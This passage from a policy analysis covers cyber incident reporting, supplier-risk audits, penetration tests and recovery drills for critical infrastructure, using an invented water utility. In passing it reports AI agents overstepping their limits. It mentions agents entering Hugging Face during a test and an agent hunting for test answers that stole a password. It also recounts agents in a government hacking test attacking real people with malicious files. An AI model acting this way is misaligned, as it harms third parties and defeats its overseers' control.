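British politicians have made much the same case. In February, Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, proposed that operators' incident reports should cover new kinds of failure by autonomous systems, even where somebody had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). In a July debate, parliamentarians complained that the cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026). In a ministerial statement of 12 October, the government said it was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later it tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

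Near-miss reporting could have covered the suspicious scanning that OpenAI noticed in June, before its agents entered Hugging Face. A report to a regulator might not have stopped the test, but it would at least have let someone with no stake in the results consider whether the test should continue.

Operators mostly object to duplication. A single incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. In the invented case, Holdfast must send two sets of reports about one break-in while it is still trying to get the intruder out. Sean Cairncross, America's national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).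 A shared form would remove much of the burden while keeping every reporting duty in place.

In 2024 CISA estimated that its draft rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years and cover about 316,000 organisations, an average of roughly $400 a year each. Even that would be harder for a small water system with no IT staff to absorb than for a bank, and most of the water system's cost would fall in the week of an attack.

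Some critics want fewer reports. Peers proposed narrowing the British definition of an incident from events "capable" of causing harm to those likely to cause it, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. That would spare regulators many trivial reports, but it might also excuse Northmere from reporting the stolen pump password, because an agent looking for test answers was unlikely to use it.

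Regulating AI developers could slow research and delay access to new models. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the October clause would give ministers very broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their models. If an energy company used a model, its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. Smith cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Such delays would also hurt defenders, who use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. However, the delays Smith cites happened before the clause could take effect, so they don't show what the clause would do.

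The objection about research is a strong argument against a power to inspect any model at any time, but a very weak one against a duty to warn owners when an agent has entered their systems. Anthropic sent such warnings within four days of starting its review, though no law required it to. Meeting a legal deadline of, say, 72 hours would take a developer a few hours of staff time per incident, and the requirement would fill the last row of the table.

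Northmere's staff would still have to believe the warning. Genuine notices often contain the same instructions as fraudulent ones, such as to change a password. Business Quarter reports that in a survey by the email company Exclaimer, 46% of British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. An email from a stranger saying that an AI had broken into the backups would look like a scam to most of Northmere's staff. Developers may therefore need to send such warnings through a national cyber agency that the company already knows.

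## What audits and tests do not establish

An operator can comply with all of these laws and still not know whether a breach at a supplier would stop its service. The laws require it to manage that risk, and regulators rely heavily on audits and tests to check whether it does. A minister would probably like those checks to prove that a breach of any one supplier cannot stop a vital service.

A cyberattack on one company has already disrupted critical national infrastructure. In June 2024, an attack on a company that runs pathology services for hospitals in south-east London led two NHS trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). A single operator might still be able to prove that an attack on another company could not disrupt its own services. Suppose that Northmere Water's directors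 want to try.

### What Northmere would have to prove

The claim divides into four smaller ones, which follow the links from a first break-in to a lost service.

| Link | Claim about each supplier | Evidence Northmere probably has |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Intruders can't get into the supplier | A certificate and a completed questionnaire |
| Movement | An intruder there can't reach the accounts that connect it to customers | A summary of the supplier's last penetration test |
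| Crossing | Those connections don't lead to anything that controls the water | Northmere's own penetration test and network diagrams |
| Loss of service | The water stays safe and keeps flowing if the supplier stops working or Northmere cuts it off | A recovery plan and a discussion exercise |

An intruder has to get through all of the first three links to reach the pumps, so that route is blocked if any one of the first three claims is true. The fourth claim has to be true for every supplier, because a supplier can fail without anyone entering Northmere's network.

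Audits are much better at disproving such claims than at proving them. One open route disproves a claim. If auditors find no open route, there may be none, or they may have looked in the wrong place.

### Certificates and supplier questionnaires

Northmere's billing supplier has a security certificate and answers a long questionnaire every year. The certificate covers the parts of the supplier's business that its auditor examined, and the questionnaire covers record encryption and staff training. Neither is likely to show that the billing software can send email in Northmere's name, because that permission is recorded in Northmere's own tenant. Northmere's auditor sees that the certificate is valid and looks no further. Both auditors may have done competent work, but nobody has checked the connection between the two companies.

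Oliver Neuberger, who leads a cybersecurity practice at the consultancy Accenture, told a House of Lords committee about a similar problem inside large firms. An attacker looks at the whole firm at once, but he said firms often organise their security by department, so the weaknesses are between departments (National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)).

Attackers often use these connections. Half of the industrial incidents in the SANS Institute's 2025 survey began with unauthorised access from outside, often through another company's remote maintenance, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 20% of organisations in the 2026 survey had a fully functional programme for managing risks from other companies.

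Until 2023, British government departments rated their own security, and officials used those ratings to estimate that 25% of government bodies met the minimum standard. Under the scheme that followed, GovAssure, departments still assess their own critical systems, but outside reviewers then check the answers. In the first round, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 systems and reviewers checked 58 of them. The National Audit Office reports that the reviewers found low standards in basics such as knowing what equipment a department owns, monitoring it and planning how to respond to incidents. Michael Brunton-Spall, the government's deputy chief information security officer, told the National Resilience Committee in April 2026 that the first two years of results had shown significant gaps in the same three areas.

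These findings are convincing evidence of weakness, but a good GovAssure result would be less convincing evidence that a department's systems are secure. Departments chose which systems to call critical, and officials excluded old "legacy" systems because many of the recommended controls wouldn't suit them. In March 2024, departments reported at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 of them red, meaning serious problems were likely and would be damaging.

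GovAssure also provides little information about suppliers. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) makes each public body responsible for the risk from its suppliers. Conventus Law notes that the plan leaves proactive checks across supply chains to its third phase, which starts in April 2029. From 2026/27, only firms in an NCSC scheme may carry out the independent reviews, according to UK Government Security. This requirement should make the results more consistent, but it doesn't extend the reviews to more systems.

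Any audit also depends on a complete list of the equipment to be checked. Honeywell, which sells industrial equipment and security, surveyed more than 600 industrial security leaders and found that 88% called their programmes mature but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT (gHale, 2026, *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk*). In another survey, 68% of critical infrastructure leaders couldn't see every connected device (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*). If Northmere's list omits the modem at a remote pumping station, its auditor will probably miss the modem too.

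### Penetration tests

Penetration testers try to break in, so they can find faults that a questionnaire would miss. The most demanding tests are in finance. Under CBEST, the British scheme, specialists first study which attackers might target a particular bank, then imitate them on its live systems. TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for similar tests. American regulators' routine assessments "pale in comparison" with the British tests, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

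The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests and counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as moving to another machine, so the count is not the number of break-ins. Testers exploited passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets, helpdesks that didn't check who was calling, and weak separation between critical systems. On average, the same firms had scored their own use of threat intelligence above their targets.

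The tests are also infrequent. The EU's DORA rules require selected financial firms to have a threat-led test at least every three years, with an attack phase of at least 12 weeks. A bank that does the minimum is therefore under test about 8% of the time. According to Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, Carl Hunt of the consultancy Beyond Blue called CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and observed that many of the weaknesses had persisted for years. A bank tested in January 2026 might not face another test until 2029, although AI models became much better at hacking during 2026.

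A test by human testers can also measure the staff's response correctly without establishing that they would stop a much faster AI agent. Suppose the testers enter Northmere's network on Monday, the IT staff notice them on Wednesday, and the testers would have reached the critical servers on Thursday. The test would count as a success for the defenders. An agent that did the same work in three hours would have reached those servers on Monday, two days before anyone noticed.

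Supplier breaches are among the most common scenarios in CBEST tests. Testers can assume that the supplier is already compromised and see what an attacker could reach inside the bank with its access. This gives good evidence about whether an attacker could get into that one bank, but it doesn't show how many other banks the same credential would open. DORA lets several firms share a pooled test that includes their common supplier, which would come much closer to showing this.

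### Exercises and recovery

Managers are far more confident about recovery than the people who would have to do it. In the 2026 SANS survey, every security leader who answered expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of office IT (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Of these leaders, 38% expected to run indefinitely with the control systems cut off from everything else, and 62% expected to manage by hand for a while. Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, 15% were sure of manual operation beyond 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

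Few organisations do the testing that would settle the disagreement. Only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical tests, such as safe mock attacks on industrial systems, and 43% described theirs as ad hoc or missing major parts. SANS warns that the sample of leaders was smaller. Most exercises are tabletop discussions. IT security staff had to attend 83% of them, but plant managers and front-line operators had to attend only 58%. A team at Northmere could therefore agree to run the works by hand without consulting anyone who knows whether the valves still work.

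Companies also commonly assume that their backups work. Neuberger told the National Resilience Committee of cases in which a company discovered only after a serious breach that its backups had stopped working some time before. A discussion exercise would not have revealed this, because everyone taking part would have believed that the company had working backups.

The survey also bears directly on Northmere's fourth claim. If their main automation supplier disappeared, 58% of respondents said they would become unable to operate within a year, and only 10% said they could carry on indefinitely. These answers show that many operators expect the permanent loss of one supplier to stop them, but they are weak evidence about a two-week outage, because a year is long enough to find another supplier.

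Exercises that involve many companies rarely use real equipment. About 250 organisations took part in GridEx, the North American power industry's main exercise, in November 2023, but the attacks and blackouts were simulated. One exception was a 2018 exercise on Plum Island, near New York, where DARPA had utility crews restart a small, isolated power grid while a team of hackers attacked it. The crews had to deal with real cables and false instrument readings, but no households depended on the grid.

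### AI evaluations

AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the practice networks it used, called ranges, had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the same month, however, Brunton-Spall told peers that the model did not seem to find new ways into well-secured networks. He may have been right about that model, but by December two newer ones had found unplanned routes through a hardened range, so an official who had relied on his answer would have needed to revise the plan within eight months.

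Researchers have started to add defenders to their tests of AI attackers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pitted AI attackers against AI defenders and found that having a defender did not guarantee protection. Protection depended on the network and the quality of the defender's actions. The attackers were told to be stealthy but often weren't, so the experiment probably overstates how easily a defender would notice a careful intruder.

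*AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises earlier tests of what agents do after getting in, because most used small networks with fixed attack paths. In its own tests, an agent tries to spread across many machines in a simulated company. This is useful evidence about movement within a company, but spread between companies matters most here. A suitable test range would need a supplier, dozens of customers with different permissions and at least one service that could fail. An agent would then have to decide which customers to enter, as the ConnectWise intruders did.

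Test environments can be unsafe, and outsiders can rarely check them. OpenAI set the scope of the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, and American developers have until 31 December to hire the auditors they promised. On 28 July 2026, security staff at AISI, a government tester, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that they sent malicious files to real people and that AISI had no purpose-built system to watch the test as it ran. If a specialist public body can miss this, developers' claims that their tests are contained need outside verification.

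### Incident figures

The main public statistics measure different things, and none of them shows how often supplier breaches stop services.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, year to August 2024 (National Audit Office) | 430 incidents, 89 of them "nationally significant" | Cases the NCSC managed because they could have been severe | Failed attempts, and how many cases stopped a service |
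| SANS, 2026 (Muncaster) | 34% of nearly 700 respondents | Organisations with at least one industrial incident in a year | Organisations that noticed nothing or didn't answer |
| Claroty, 2026 | 58% of 2,000 respondents | Organisations reporting an attack that affected operations in a year | How badly operations suffered |
| Waterfall, 2025 | 57 cases | Publicly recorded attacks on industrial operations | Attacks that victims kept quiet |

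The 58% comes from a Claroty press release of October 2026, and the last figure from Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*. Both companies sell industrial security. The surveys' figures are much higher than the public tally. In the SANS survey, 34% of 696 organisations is about 237, and 72% of incidents caused downtime, so perhaps 170 organisations lost some time. That one survey's total is three times Waterfall's public tally. The periods don't match exactly, and "downtime" could mean one control-room screen going dark for an hour. Even so, most such incidents probably never become public.

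Trends are also hard to determine. Muncaster reports that the share of organisations with an incident rose from 22% to 34% in a year, or about 1.5 times, while Zorz puts the increase at 1.7 times. Zorz also writes that respondents caught more than half of incidents within a day in 2025, but SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) says "nearly half". The number of respondents roughly doubled between the two surveys. Incidents probably increased, but the exact rate is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

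Some incidents are missing because the victims never saw them. In the 2026 survey, only 13% of organisations said they could fully see an attack's progress across both office and industrial networks. Other incidents are deliberately withheld. Brunton-Spall said the government generally doesn't publish details of attacks on itself, because attackers could learn which ones it had detected. It does share them internally, but the National Audit Office found some departments reluctant to do so. News can also arrive late, as it did after the Medicare breach.

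### What partial checks are worth

Many security professionals would reply that no sensible person expects audits and tests to provide proof, and that several imperfect checks still make an attack less likely to succeed. For example, if checks halve an intruder's chance at each of the four links, the chance of completing the whole chain falls to a sixteenth of what it was. The gain is smaller if one forgotten system undermines several checks at once, but it is still worthwhile.

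There is some field evidence too. The SANS Institute says that in the incidents Dragos studied for its 2026 report, the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-structured networks. Insane Cyber, summarising the 2025 SANS survey, says that sites under mandatory rules suffered fewer financial and safety effects. Regulated sites may also be larger and richer, which may explain part of the difference. These sources also sell training or security products. But the finding about network structure is plausible, because a slower intruder gives defenders more time.

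A complete test would also be dangerous. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* warns that active scanning, in which a tool sends messages to devices to identify them, can disrupt industrial processes. A tester who disabled chlorine dosing at Northmere would learn whether the safety system worked, but if it didn't, untreated water could reach a town.

Both points are right and justify continuing with partial checks, but not telling a minister that the claim is proved. Testing copies of the equipment, reviewing paperwork and running planned drills are also much less dangerous than testing live equipment, and could provide much of the missing evidence.

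### Checks that would show more

#### Permission audits

Northmere should start by listing every outside program and company with access to its systems, what each can read or change, and when it last used that access. One person could probably do this for the cloud tenant in a few days. The list would show the most an intruder could do through each approved connection, whether or not the supplier is certified. It would have revealed the billing software's email permission, but not a modem that nobody had recorded.

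A regulator that collected such lists from every operator could also see which suppliers had powerful access to many of them. At present, that may become clear only after an attack. The combined list would be very useful to an attacker, so the regulator would have to protect it well.

#### Agent-run tests on replicas

Operators could let AI agents attack a copy of their network whenever a much stronger model appears. AISI tried something similar over two weeks, when its staff used several models to examine a staging version of its own research platform, a copy kept for trying out changes. AISI says they found a previously unknown fault that let attackers impersonate other users. In a separate month-long trial, teams used AI to scan the code of nine government organisations, but did not simulate attacks on their networks (Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026)). The UK government's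 *When AI leaves the lab* explains that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

A replica test would show whether current agents can find a route through Northmere's design and how long they take. If the night-cover technicians defend the replica, the test would also show whether they can respond in time. The replica must have no connection to the internet or to the real works, and somebody must watch the agents throughout.

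If agents attacked the copy 100 times and always failed, their true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried thirty utilities built to the same design would have about a 60% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. The tests would also not cover anything that Northmere had forgotten to include in the copy.

#### Joint recovery drills

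In a useful drill, Northmere, the hospital group and the three councils would all lose Northmere's managed service provider on the same day. Each would restore an important system from backup onto blank machines. Northmere would also run one treatment works by hand for three days in a quiet month, with the automatic controls ready to take over. The drill would show how long recovery takes, whether the backups work, and who has to wait when they all call the same engineers.

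Organisations that test at least annually and include industrial systems in their recovery plans expect to recover faster. According to Zorz, 46% of them said they could restore their most important site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and a drill would measure the actual time. Better-run companies may also be more likely to hold tests, so testing may not fully explain the difference.

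#### Shared incident records

In the Lords session, Lord Oates suggested treating cyberattacks on companies like a notifiable disease, which a doctor must report to the authorities in confidence. Neuberger thought there was a good argument for it. The proposed reporting laws cover part of this, but most of them ask about a single organisation's incident. A shared record would also need to link victims of the same supplier breach and use the same few entries for each:

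- how many organisations the attacker tried, and how many it entered
- whether the attacker got data, control of a system or neither
- how many hours of service customers lost, and whether the attack or a precautionary shutdown caused the loss
- when the intrusion began, and when somebody noticed it

With a few years of such records, officials could estimate how often a supplier breach reaches an operator and how often a service then stops. They could publish yearly totals without revealing which attacks they had detected. The totals would exclude intrusions nobody noticed, though the dates in the records would show how long the known ones had stayed hidden.
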